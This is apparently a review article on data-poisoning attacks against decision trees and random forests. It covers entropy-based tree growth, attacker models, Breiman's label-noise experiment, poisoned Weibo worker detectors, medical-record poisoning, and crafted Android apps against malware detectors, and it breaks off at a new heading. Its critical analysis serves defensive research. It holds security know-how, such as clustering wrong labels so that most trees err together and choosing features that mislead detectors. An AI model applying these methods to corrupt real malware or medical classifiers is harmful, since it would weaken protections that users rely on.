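# Poisoning attacks on decision trees and random forests: what they did and what they assumed

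## How trees learn and how attackers are described

A decision tree classifies an input by testing its measured properties one after another until it reaches a label. A single tree is easy to read but often not very accurate, so practitioners usually combine many. These combinations have long been a default choice for tabular data, including the file properties that antivirus companies use to train malware detectors.

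A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which a classifier learns, so that the trained classifier makes errors the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead changes an input at prediction time, without touching the training data. Evasion requires control of the input, which some attackers lack. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer cannot edit the app, but may be able to get misleading files into the detector's training data.

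Most research on poisoning has dealt with models other than decision trees. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, listed attacks on support vector machines, linear classifiers and neural networks, and found that researchers had largely neglected trees. This is partly because of the way trees learn.

### How a tree grows

The training set is a table in which each row is one example, made up of a list of numbers, called features, and a label. In a two-class problem, the label is positive or negative. For a malware detector, the features might include a file's size and its number of sections, and "positive" might mean malicious. Each internal node of a decision tree holds one feature f and one threshold v. An example goes left if its value for f is at most v, and right otherwise. It continues down the tree until it reaches a leaf, whose label is the prediction.

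In the training procedure that Calzavara and colleagues set out, the tree starts as a single leaf holding every example. The algorithm first lists candidate splits. In the simplest version these are all the pairs (f, v) for which some example in the leaf has the value v on feature f. It then scores each candidate by how well it would separate the labels. The score rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. For a set D in which a share p of the examples is positive and a share q = 1 − p is negative,

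H(D) = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q).

Entropy is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a split is the fall in entropy that it produces. If D has n examples, and the split sends a set L of n₁ examples to the left and a set R of n₂ examples to the right, then

G(D, f, v) = H(D) − [(n₁/n) · H(L) + (n₂/n) · H(R)].

The algorithm picks the split with the largest gain, turns the leaf into a node with two new leaves, and repeats the procedure on each new leaf, using only the examples that reach it. It stops splitting a leaf when no split yields a gain or the tree reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum depth. Each leaf then takes the label that most of its examples have. Some implementations use Gini impurity, a similar measure of how mixed the labels are, instead of entropy.

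For example, a set of eleven points, six positive and five negative, has an entropy of −(6/11 · log₂ 6/11 + 5/11 · log₂ 5/11), or 0.99, which is close to the maximum. One candidate split sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right. The left side then has an entropy of 0.72 and the right side 0.92. Their average, weighted by 5/11 and 6/11, is 0.83, so the gain is about 0.16. A perfect split would gain 0.99, but the algorithm adopts this one if no other candidate does better. If the tree stops growing there, the left leaf predicts positive and the right leaf negative, and the tree classifies eight of the eleven points correctly, compared with six for a single leaf.

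The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a split once it has chosen it, and all the splits below depend on that choice. The gain depends only on the counts of positives and negatives on each side of the split, so changing a label changes the gain. The Timber attack exploits this. One label has little effect at the root of a tree grown from thousands of examples, but deeper nodes hold far fewer examples, so a single one can decide which split the algorithm chooses.

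### Forests, boosting and the missing gradient

A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained independently on a random part of the examples or features, and it predicts by majority vote. If each tree is trained on only some of the examples, a poisoned example reaches only some of the trees, and the attacker has to change the predictions of enough trees to change the majority.

Gradient-boosted trees train one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Malware Detection Through Memory Analysis* (2026) describes each new tree as fitting pseudo-residuals, numbers that indicate the direction in which the current predictions need correcting. In the usual two-class setting, an example's pseudo-residual is its label, written as 1 or 0, minus the probability that the trees so far assign to the positive class. If a malicious file (label 1) currently has a probability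 of 0.3, its pseudo-residual is 0.7, and the next tree should raise its score. A false label enters this calculation the same way as a true one. As long as the ensemble disagrees with the false label, the residual stays large and later trees continue to push the prediction toward that label. LightGBM and XGBoost are common implementations, and LightGBM gains speed by grouping feature values into bins before it searches for splits.

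The "gradient" in the name is the slope of the error with respect to the ensemble's own output. Standard poisoning methods need a different one, the slope of the trained model's error with respect to its training data. These methods treat poisoning as two nested problems, an arrangement known as bilevel optimisation. In the inner problem the victim finds the model m(P) that has the lowest loss on the training data, including the attacker's poison P. In the outer problem the attacker looks for the P that gives this model the highest loss on the inputs the attacker cares about:

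choose P to maximise Loss(V, m(P)), where m(P) minimises the loss on T ∪ P.

Here T is the clean training data and V is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants errors. If the model is a neural network or a linear classifier, its parameters change smoothly with the data. The attacker can compute how a small change to a poison point would affect the parameters and, through them, the outer loss, and can then move the point in small steps that increase that loss.

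A tree has no such slope for the attacker to follow. If one training point shifts slightly, training will nearly always select the same splits, and the predictions on V will not change. A slightly larger shift may change a split, and a whole branch may change at once. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Calzavara and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot formulate the poisoning of trees as a traditional bilevel problem and need specialized algorithms. This is slightly too strong, because the problem can be written down for a tree as well as for a network, and only the gradient method of solving it fails. The conclusion also applies only to trees grown greedily. It does not carry over to a separate line of research, including *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), that trains tree models by gradient descent.

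An attacker therefore needs another method against ordinary trees. One option is a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on the model. Another is to design the poison on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. An attacker with enough knowledge and computing time can also retrain the tree repeatedly to see which changes do the most damage.

### Where tree models stand in 2026

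Trees now compete on tabular data with tabular foundation models, neural networks that train once, typically on synthetic tables, and then predict on a new table without further training. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared boosted trees, conventional neural networks and the foundation model TabPFN at default settings on 1,815 datasets and found a near tie. Boosted trees did best on 31.6%, conventional networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, in an older version, on 34.5%. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) found foundation models competitive on tables of up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and conventional networks still led on larger tables, and on tasks where the test cases come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. By November 2026 foundation models led the public leaderboard TabArena, ahead of tuned tree ensembles,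 according to *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026), a report from a company that sells such models.

Malware detection looks more favourable to trees. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same 600,000 or so files and scored them on accuracy, performance on files from later years, resistance to evasion, and speed. LightGBM with the EMBER features, a widely used set of hand-designed measurements of Windows programs, narrowly came first, scoring 0.86 overall against 0.85 for the best network that reads raw bytes. It was also the only tree model and the only model to use hand-designed features, and no tabular foundation model was included, so the result may owe as much to the features as to the trees. Trees probably also benefit from the size of malware training sets, which run to hundreds of thousands or millions of files.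 Purucker and colleagues found that foundation models still lagged in that range.

### How malware data reaches a classifier

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) estimates that a good malware detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is harder to cover than malware because it exists in so many versions and custom builds. Security companies therefore often rely on outside platforms, where the public submits files and a pool of antivirus engines scans them to produce the labels. A company acquires these labelled files and may add a smaller, vetted collection of its own. It then extracts features from every file, trains the classifier and deploys it.

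*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed labelling rule for the public dataset of the same name. Joyce and colleagues identified files on the day they were first submitted to VirusTotal, a platform that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They based the labels on a scan at least 30 days later, to give the products time to catch up with new threats. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if five or more unrelated products did, and discarded the files in between. Products that share an engine or an owner did not count as unrelated. From the remaining files they drew 50,500 a week at random, skipping near-duplicates, and the first 52 weeks formed a training set of 2,626,000 files. Their feature extractor turns each file into at most 2,568 numbers, and their benchmark classifier is LightGBM. The threshold of five is a convention.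 In the original EMBER dataset, as Severi and colleagues describe it, at least 40 engines flagged each malicious file.

An outsider can attack a malware detector at the first stage of its life by submitting files, without breaking into anything. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides that life into four stages: building the dataset, extracting features, creating the model and deploying it. It assigns dataset poisoning to the first stage because the contamination begins there, although the wrong verdicts appear only after deployment. Because malware changes, operators periodically retrain their detectors and add newly identified malware to the database, so an attacker whose files miss one round of training can try for the next.

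Labels are harder to manipulate, because antivirus engines assign them and a submitter cannot mark a malicious file as harmless. Much of the work on malware therefore concerns clean-label attacks, in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. Attackers can still influence labels indirectly, because the engines react to what is in a file. Label spoofing, a much later attack, exploits this.

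The company extracts features and trains the classifier itself, so an outsider can influence these steps only through the contents of the files they submit. Researchers distinguish feature space, the numbers the classifier takes as input, from problem space, the real files or apps those numbers come from. An attacker may calculate an ideal poison example in feature space and then find that no working program has those numbers.

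Routine data cleaning also hinders poisoning. The selection rules of Joyce and colleagues would reduce a week's batch of near-identical poison files to one, and the random draw might leave that one out.

### Questions to ask of an attack

Published attacks on trees differ so much in their assumptions that a success figure means little unless the reader knows the attacker's goal, what the attacker knew and could change, and how much of the training set the attacker poisoned.

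Attackers' goals fall into a few established types. An availability attack lowers the classifier's overall accuracy and is naturally measured by the accuracy lost. The victim may well notice, since any routine test on clean data will show the drop. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen input and leaves overall accuracy intact. To check for collateral damage, Suciu and colleagues divide the poisoned classifier's performance by a clean classifier's. A value near 1 means the attack has little effect on ordinary test results.

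A backdoor attack teaches the model to give a chosen answer to any input that carries a trigger, a particular set of feature values. In the version Severi and colleagues study, the attacker plants harmless files carrying the trigger in the training data and later adds the same trigger to malware. Ideally for the attacker, the backdoored classifier returns the attacker's preferred label on every input with the trigger and agrees with a cleanly trained classifier on every other input. The usual measure for targeted and backdoor attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong prediction the attacker wanted.

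The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker corrupts or adds. This percentage can mislead, because the work an attacker must do also depends on the size of the dataset. A rate of one per cent means ten rows in a thousand-row table, but about 26,000 files in the EMBER2024 training set. The attacker would have to get about 505 files past the selection rules every week for a year.

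Suciu and colleagues proposed describing an attacker's knowledge and means along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. They also designed a targeted attack called StingRay.

| Dimension | What it covers | Questions about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features the attacker knows | Which ones could the victim keep secret? Can the attacker obtain their exact values? |
| Algorithm | The learning algorithm the attacker uses to design the poison | Does the attacker know the victim's type of model, its training procedure and its learned parameters? |
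| Instances | The labelled training examples the attacker has | Does the attacker have all of the victim's training set, part of it or none? Is it enough to train a good surrogate? |
| Leverage | The features the attacker can modify | Which ones are within reach, and what else changes along with them? |

An attacker who lacks knowledge on any of the first three dimensions builds a less accurate surrogate of the victim's model, so they may misjudge what the poison will do. Limited leverage is a separate problem, because an attacker who knows a detector perfectly may still be unable to alter the features that matter, and may have to submit more files to compensate.

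Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector that shows why the dimensions should be assessed separately. Its architecture is public, but its training data is private and comes from customers' machines. Some of its features are known, such as the system calls a program makes, while others are undisclosed, such as a program's reputation score. An attacker would know the algorithm well, some of the features, and almost nothing about the training instances.

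The four dimensions leave out the attacker's goal and don't treat control over labels as a dimension of its own. Suciu and colleagues handle these matters separately. They assume that the attacker cannot set labels, and they treat the number of poison examples as a budget. A description of an attack on trees should state whether the attacker controls labels, because several of the strongest results depend on an attacker who can change them at will.

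Many papers use an older and coarser vocabulary, in which an attacker is either "white-box" or "black-box". The meaning of "white-box" is fairly stable, and Calzavara and colleagues use it for an attacker with complete knowledge of the training data, the algorithm and its settings. The meaning of "black-box" varies much more. Calzavara and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows nothing about the training process. Ponte and colleagues, writing about evasion, use it for one who can query the detector and read its scores, which is substantial access. Severi and colleagues use it for one with limited knowledge of the model's architecture. Suciu and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018, when they compared two earlier papers on black-box attackers. The attacker knew the full set of features in one paper and only the raw data in the other.

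The ambiguity matters in malware detection, where companies tend to protect themselves by hiding features rather than algorithms. Many black-box experiments design an attack on one learning algorithm and test it on another that uses the same features. Success in such a test is weak evidence that the attack would work on a detector whose owner has kept half the features secret.

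## Random label noise and the first deliberate attacks, 2001–2015

Statisticians had studied how well random forests cope with accidental errors in their training data before anyone attacked forests through that data. Most large datasets contain some wrong labels, and a method is of limited use if a few of them can disrupt it. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which set out the method in its standard form, included an experiment with randomly altered labels.

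### Breiman's noise experiment

Breiman compared forests with AdaBoost, an early boosting method by Freund and Schapire. AdaBoost trains classifiers one after another, and after each round it gives more weight to the examples the latest one got wrong. Dietterich had found in 1998 that randomly altered labels damaged AdaBoost more than they damaged bagging, which trains each tree on its own random sample of the examples. Breiman repeated the test with Forest-RI, which chooses each split from a small random group of features, and Forest-RC, which chooses it from random weighted sums of features.

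The nine datasets were small, with 208 to 768 examples each. Breiman set aside a random tenth of each for testing and trained the three methods on the rest. He then trained them again after changing 5% of the training labels to some other class, chosen at random. He did this 50 times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage increase in test error with the noisy labels, starting with the dataset on which AdaBoost's error rose most.

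| Dataset | Forest-RI | Forest-RC | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 6.3 | 4.6 | 48.9 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8 | 11.1 | 43.2 |
| Ionosphere | 3.8 | 5.7 | 27.7 |
| Soybean | 3.2 | 8.5 | 26.9 |
| Sonar | −6.6 | 4.2 | 15.1 |
| Liver | −0.2 | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| Ecoli | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Diabetes | 1.7 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Glass | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Across the nine datasets, error rose by an average of about 21% for AdaBoost, 2% for Forest-RI and 5% for Forest-RC. Ecoli was the only dataset on which the forests did no better than AdaBoost. The negative figures, which mean that error fell, are probably due to chance, since each sonar test set was a tenth of the data, or only about 21 examples.

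These are relative increases, and the absolute changes are much smaller. AdaBoost's error on the breast cancer data was about 3.2% without noise, so a 43.2% increase raises it to roughly 4.6%. The 10.3% increase on the liver data is larger in absolute terms, about three percentage points, because the error without noise was already near 31%.

Breiman attributed the difference to AdaBoost's weights. An example with a wrong label tends to stay misclassified, so AdaBoost gives it more and more weight, and later trees try harder to fit it. A forest never concentrates weight on particular examples. Breiman found it curious that the damage to AdaBoost varied so much between datasets, and noted that glass and ecoli, which have several classes, were among the least affected. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because soybean has 19 and AdaBoost's error on it rose by 26.9%.

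Gradient-boosted trees share some of this weakness because false labels leave large residuals. But in the usual two-class setting, a residual cannot exceed 1, while AdaBoost can keep raising an example's weight. Breiman's figures for AdaBoost therefore do not reliably show how much false labels would harm LightGBM or XGBoost.

### Why voting removes random errors but not chosen ones

Breiman also gave a theory of when voting works. The margin of a forest on an example is the share of trees that vote for the right class, minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong class. The strength of the forest, s, is its average margin. The correlation, ρ, measures how far the trees tend to be right and wrong on the same examples. If s is positive, then

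error of the forest ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s².

Breiman acknowledged that the bound is loose, but it identifies the two quantities that matter, the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. A forest of rather weak trees can still be accurate if their mistakes differ. Wrong labels scattered at random mislead different trees in different places, and the other trees outvote the misled ones. An attacker can instead cluster the wrong labels so that most trees make the same mistake.

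Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels in a training set are wrong, and the set includes a group of 20 very similar malicious files. If the errors fall at random, the group will contain one wrong label on average, and the chance that a majority of its labels (11 or more) are wrong is about one in five billion. An attacker can put 15 of the 50 errors in this group. Each tree in Breiman's forests trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the training set, which omits about a third of the examples, but nearly every tree will still receive more wrong labels than right ones from the group. If the trees follow the local majority, the forest will classify a new file of the same kind as harmless.

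Growing more trees doesn't help. Breiman proved that a forest's error settles at a limit as trees are added, which is why larger forests do not overfit. But all the trees learn from the same training set, so if that set is poisoned, the error settles at the limit for a forest trained on poisoned data. The attack in the example would also barely change the average error on a random test set, which is what Breiman measured, because it needs only 15 wrong labels in 1,000 and harms only files of one kind.

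The experiment therefore supports only the claim that forests tolerate a modest rate of random label errors on small datasets. Later work, such as *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023), tested label switching as an attack.

Some security systems generate signatures for network worms by finding byte patterns common to suspicious traffic. In 2006, Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker who controlled no labels could use carefully constructed traffic to keep such a system from learning a useful signature, even when every example was labeled correctly.

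### Poisoned detectors of paid workers

The first attack on forests considered here came from a setting where the attacker had both a motive and the means. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied websites where customers pay people to spread advertising, rumours or spam through their social media accounts. Two such sites in China, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, kept public records of completed jobs and the accounts that did them. The researchers used these records to identify 28,947 active worker accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. They then trained detectors to distinguish workers from normal users by 35 behavioural features, such as whether their posts came in bursts and how many posts drew comments.

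The researchers ran the poisoning tests on four kinds of detector: a random forest of 20 trees, a single decision tree called J48, and two support vector machines, which separate the classes by fitting one boundary between them. The forest was the most accurate on clean data, at about 95%, followed by J48. The forest reached 99% on workers who had completed more than 100 jobs, whom the researchers called professionals.

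The weak point was the source of the labels. Anyone building such a detector would take the list of known workers from the sites' own records, and the sites' administrators profit from the campaigns that the detector is meant to stop. By adding a normal user's account to those records, they can get it into the training set labelled as a worker, without needing access to the detector or the computers it runs on. They have no such control over the label "normal", which the detector's owner assigns to accounts drawn from Weibo at large.

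This attack requires no knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues simulated it with 14,000 accounts in each class, replacing some of the workers with randomly chosen normal users. They tested the detectors on 28,000 other, correctly labeled accounts and repeated each test ten times. The attack raised the false positive rate, the share of normal users the detector mistook for workers, but hardly changed the share of workers the detector missed. As the number of poison accounts approached the number of real workers, false positives rose by more than ten percentage points for the forest and for J48, but by less than five for the better of the support vector machines. J48's results also varied widely between batches of poison accounts, as one would expect of a single greedy tree.

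This experiment favoured the attacker more than Breiman's did, which would explain why its result seems to contradict his. Breiman changed 5% of the labels, and the errors ran in every direction. At the highest poisoning level Wang and colleagues tested, about 7,000 of the 28,000 training accounts (25%) were poison, and all of these were normal users labelled as workers. They made up a third of the normal users in the training set. With errors that dense, random selection alone will produce pockets where the wrong label is in the majority.

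The forest might have done better in the poisoning tests if its trees had been more varied. Wang and colleagues gave their trees 30 of the 35 features, a setting they chose for its accuracy on clean data and kept for these tests. Breiman had found on the sonar data that once each split could choose among more than about four features, the trees became more alike but no stronger.

An administrator who knows even one of the detector's features can do more damage with the same number of accounts. Workers' posts seldom draw comments, so Wang and colleagues added only normal users whose posts often do. The detector then learned to associate frequent comments with paid work, and wrongly flagged more normal users than it had after random poisoning. Adding only users with fewer than 150 followers had a similar effect. In the worst case, the error rate rose by more than 20 points. The support vector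 machines were again less affected than the trees.

The ranking changed when the researchers poisoned the other class by labelling workers as normal users. All four detectors missed more workers, but the forest missed the fewest. This attack is much harder to carry out because the normal examples come from a service with more than 500 million users. An attacker would have to add a very large number of accounts to make up a noticeable share of any sample.

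Wang and colleagues also considered a subtler option, in which the administrators change how their workers behave. For instance, a site could impose random delays between jobs so that posts no longer came in bursts. The labels stay correct, but the two classes become harder to separate. This is partly evasion, because the workers behave differently both in the training data and afterwards. These changes did little harm. The largest effect, a rise of four points in J48's error, came when workers imitated the way normal users interact with others, which would be difficult to arrange in practice. When the researchers combined the three easiest changes, the forest's false positives fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, and the share of workers it missed rose from 3.4% to 4.2%.

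They concluded that, in general, the more closely a model fits its data, the more vulnerable it is to an adversary, but that random forest is an exception and "often achieves both high accuracy and robustness". The poisoning results only partly support this exception. The forest withstood changes in workers' behaviour and poison in the normal class, but it did clearly worse than the support vector machines against false entries in the sites' records, the attack the administrators could most easily carry out.

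Even that attack has weaknesses. False entries make it harder for paying customers to find qualified workers, so Wang and colleagues never let the poison accounts outnumber the real ones. A detector's owner can also collect records from several sites, or pose as a customer, pay for a job and see which accounts carry it out. The administrators cannot control labels obtained this way.

### Poisoned medical records

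A poisoned medical classifier can harm patients directly. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) proposed a general procedure for attacking such classifiers and tested it with six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. The paper first appeared online in July 2014.

The procedure adds new records to the training set without changing the existing ones. It does not depend on the victim's learning algorithm, so it avoids the obstacle that decision trees present to gradient-based poisoning. The attacker can aim to cause errors of any kind or to make the classifier favour a particular class, for example by reporting more sick patients as healthy. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues call the second kind of error "targeted", although it affects a whole class of patients rather than one chosen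 individual.

A missed diagnosis can be fatal, while a false one distresses the patient. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues point out that enough false diagnoses might also lead users to abandon the system. The survey *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) describes what is apparently the same attack on six models for diagnosing hypothyroidism, in which the attacker aimed to prevent the diagnosis.

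The procedure works when the attacker has only statistics of the training set, and in some cases without any access to the training data, though it is then less effective. In terms of the FAIL framework, the attacker can know nothing about the algorithm and have none of the instances. This matters for medical data because hospitals guard individual records closely but often publish summary figures about their patients.

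The attacker must also get records into the training set with diagnoses that suit the attack, because supervised learning requires a diagnosis for every record. Someone who can write to a patient database could do this, but a patient who misreports symptoms could not, because a doctor would still decide what diagnosis to enter. The procedure applies to both fixed and evolving datasets, so an attacker may have repeated chances if a hospital adds new cases and retrains its model.

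The damage to a forest in such a setting depends heavily on how the data are corrupted. When *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020) altered the recorded patient status in 30% of a training set, accuracy fell by 2.15% with a random forest and by 28.21% with logistic regression, a linear classifier. The random forest result is close to Breiman's account of forests tolerating scattered errors, but it gives little evidence of how they would handle records designed to produce a particular mistake.

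As a defence, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed tracking several measures of a model's accuracy and treating unusual deviations as a sign of poisoning. Like the attack, this does not depend on the learning algorithm. The choice of measures matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients have a disease and a clean model detects 45 of them. If poisoning reduces this to 30 and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, which might pass for ordinary variation between groups of patients, but the share of sick patients detected falls from 90% to 60%.

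No such measure would reveal an attack on a single patient, because one changed prediction in 1,000 changes overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The defence also depends on test data with trustworthy labels. The owner of a detector trained on the paid-work sites' records might well test it on part of the same records. Some of the "workers" in that test set would be normal users whom the administrators had added, and classifying them correctly as normal would count as an error.

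## Crafted apps against Android malware detectors, 2016–2018

Malware authors write programs that detectors learn from, so they can influence training data without the database access that the attacks on lists of paid workers and on medical records required. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Automated poisoning attacks and defenses in malware detection systems*, simulated attackers who use this influence against Android malware detectors, including a random forest. The work began as a conference poster in 2016 and appeared in print in 2018, together with a defence called KuafuDet.

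### Which features change, and how

An Android app is a package that includes compiled code and a manifest, a file declaring what the app needs from the phone. Chen and colleagues described each app with 195 features, each set to 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. The manifest supplied 61 permissions (such as permission to send text messages), 12 intents (messages between components) and 5 hardware features (such as the camera). The code supplied 97 API calls, which are requests to functions that Android provides. The other 20 features are for sequences of calls that suggest malicious behaviour, such as reading the phone's ID and then opening an internet connection.

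The simulated attacker alters only the 175 simple features, because sequences are harder to disguise. The attacker usually adds entries common in harmless apps to a malicious app's manifest and code, while leaving the harmful code in place. Chen and colleagues found that altering API calls had more effect than altering permissions.

To choose the changes, they adapted an algorithm that Papernot and colleagues had published in 2016 for fooling neural networks. It calculates how much each feature of a malicious app affects the classifier's verdict, changes the feature that pushes the verdict furthest toward "harmless", and recalculates. It stops when the classifier calls the app harmless or the number of changes reaches a limit. A setting C controls how aggressive the attack is. If x is the present value of a feature, the permitted change δ satisfies

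C(0 − x) ≤ δ ≤ C(1 − x).

With C = 1, the attacker can add any absent feature or remove any present one. With C = 0.33, the formula would allow the attacker to raise an absent feature only to 0.33, which makes no sense for a permission that an app either requests or doesn't. Chen and colleagues therefore treat C as the probability of adding a particular feature. C measures how heavily the attacker edits each app, not the poisoning rate.

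This algorithm finds apps that an already trained model misjudges. It doesn't calculate which apps would do the most damage if a new model were trained on them, which is the harder problem in poisoning. It also needs a gradient, and a forest has no useful one because its votes change in jumps. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a gradient for the forest, but they may have computed it on a surrogate model.

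The crafted apps enter the training set with false labels. Chen and colleagues write only that the attacker "fakes" labels, but their defence relabels disguised malware in the training set as malicious, so the crafted apps must have been labelled harmless.

### The three attackers

The weak attacker (C = 0.33) knows nothing about the statistics of the training features or labels. It adds examples with random features and invented labels, which requires no knowledge of the classifier and amounts to adding noise.

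The strong attacker (C = 0.67) knows which features the detector uses and can obtain its labelled training data, which come from public sources. This attacker picks publicly available malware at random, alters some of its features and gives it false labels. The attacker lacks the time and money to change an app's statistics completely.

The sophisticated attacker (C = 1) knows the full feature set and has the resources to give an app any statistics. This attacker can make harmless and malicious apps look almost identical during training by manipulating nearly all the features.

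Chen and colleagues also assume, as a general condition, that the attacker has full access to the classifier. This hardly fits the weak attacker, and they never vary that access separately. Each stronger attacker also both knows more about the data and can edit apps more freely, so the results cannot show which matters more.

### What the detectors lost

The full collection held 252,900 apps, of which 242,500 were harmless and came from the Google Play store, and 10,400 were malware from four other sources. Chen and colleagues trained on 16,000 apps, half of them malicious, and tested on 4,000. Their breakdown of the test set adds up to 4,400, but their reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of apps if the test set held 2,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious apps.

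They tested the random forest alongside a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an app according to the most similar apps in the training set. Figures in the table are percentages, and "filter" means KuafuDet's defence.

| Classifier | Attacker | Malware missed | Accuracy | Malware missed, with filter | Accuracy, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 2.50 | 96.35 | – | – |
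| Random forest | Weak | 5.60 | 94.80 | 4.70 | 95.65 |
| Random forest | Strong | 41.80 | 76.40 | 11.20 | 92.00 |
| Random forest | Sophisticated | 55.90 | 67.85 | 14.50 | 88.85 |
| Support vector machine | None | 4.90 | 94.95 | – | – |
| Support vector machine | Weak | 8.60 | 93.10 | 5.80 | 94.50 |
| Support vector machine | Strong | 49.80 | 72.50 | 10.00 | 92.40 |
| Support vector machine | Sophisticated | 62.60 | 64.30 | 12.60 | 89.30 |
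| Nearest neighbour | None | 3.40 | 95.80 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour | Weak | 5.90 | 94.55 | 4.10 | 95.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | Strong | 26.20 | 84.40 | 9.20 | 92.90 |
| Nearest neighbour | Sophisticated | 45.40 | 72.00 | 11.60 | 90.45 |

On a test set of 2,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless apps, the forest missed 50 malicious apps before the sophisticated attack and 1,118 after it. The number of harmless apps it wrongly flagged rose much less, from 96 to 168. Almost all the added errors were therefore missed malware, which is what the attacker wants, but the 28.5-point drop in accuracy would be easy to notice.

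The forest was the most accurate of the three classifiers before the attack, but the nearest-neighbour classifier held up better against the two stronger attackers. Chen and colleagues attributed this to its greater resistance to random noise. Their figures don't support this explanation, because only the weak attacker adds random noise, and the forest did slightly better against that attacker.

They also attacked three published Android detectors, DroidAPIMiner, Drebin and MaMaDroid, which then missed 80.05%, 75.20% and 68.95% of malware. For a fair comparison, they ran all three with support vector machines, so these results don't measure the attack's effect on random forests.

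Chen and colleagues never state the poisoning rate, only that the sophisticated attacker adds "thousands" of examples. If that means at least 2,000 on top of the original 16,000, the crafted apps made up at least 11% of the enlarged training set. On their project page, *KuafuDet*, they list the camouflaged training files and offer data to researchers on request, so it may be possible to recover the exact rate.

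### How KuafuDet filters disguised malware

KuafuDet connects training and detection in a loop. It extracts features from labelled apps and trains a classifier on them offline, then uses the classifier to detect malware among new apps from online markets. A filter called the camouflage detector picks out apps that the classifier labelled harmless but that are probably malware. The system adds these apps, along with the malware the classifier caught, to the data for the next round of training.

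The filter relies on disguised malware resembling both harmless and malicious apps. Chen and colleagues hand-picked some of the apps that the classifier placed furthest on each side, and assumed that nobody had poisoned these. The filter compares other apps with them on three similarity measures. The simplest is the Jaccard index, the number of features two apps share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one app has 10 features, another has 12 and they share 8, the index is 8/14, or 0.57. A weighted version counts common features more heavily than rare ones. Cosine similarity divides the 8 shared features by the square root of 10 × 12, which gives 0.73. The filter marks an app as suspicious if it falls within a chosen range on any of the three measures, and the system can then relabel it as malicious and retrain.

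Against the sophisticated attacker, the filter raised the forest's accuracy by 21 points, the support vector machine's by 25 and the nearest-neighbour classifier's by about 18. The abstract's claim of a gain of "at least 15%" holds for this attacker but not for the strong or weak one. The nearest-neighbour classifier gained only 8.5 points against the strong attacker, and no classifier gained more than 1.4 against the weak attacker. The defended forest still missed 14.5% of malware, nearly six times the share it missed before the attack.

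The filter would be less reliable if the attacker could influence the reference apps, which the classifier helps to select. An attacker who controls nearly all the training features might well produce some of the apps that the classifier scores as most harmless. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could estimate the similarity thresholds, but thought this would be difficult because the thresholds change with the reference apps. They also argued that the best way to avoid the filter involves an unsolved problem in mathematics, finding the largest collection of sets that overlap by less than a given amount. But an attacker needs only a large enough collection. Chen and colleagues reported no test against an attacker who designs apps with the filter in mind.

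### Poisoning or evasion?

Much of Chen and colleagues' evidence that their three attackers exist concerns evasion. They examined real malware that an earlier detector had classified as harmless. One app requested seven permissions it never used, and when they deleted the requests, the detector classified it as malicious. Another hid sensitive API calls in a file disguised as an image. These apps are evidence that malware authors disguise their products, but not that anyone had corrupted a training set.

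The main experiment has a similar weakness. To isolate the effect of poisoning, one would train one classifier on clean data and another on poisoned data, then test both on the same unaltered malware. Chen and colleagues poisoned the training set but do not say whether the test malware was unaltered. When accuracy fell slightly as they added more crafted apps, they attributed this to "more potential evasion".

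The distinction matters because evasion alone can cause losses this large. In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2019) left the training data unchanged and altered fewer than 25 features of each malicious app. A fully informed attacker reduced the detection rate of Drebin's support vector machine from 100% to 0%. Random forests resisted better in their tests, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment the forest did almost as badly as the support vector machine. Poisoned training data might explain why, but the two studies used different features and data, so the comparison is weak. Later papers, including *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), classify Chen and colleagues' work as poisoning.

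### Would the attack work on a real detector?

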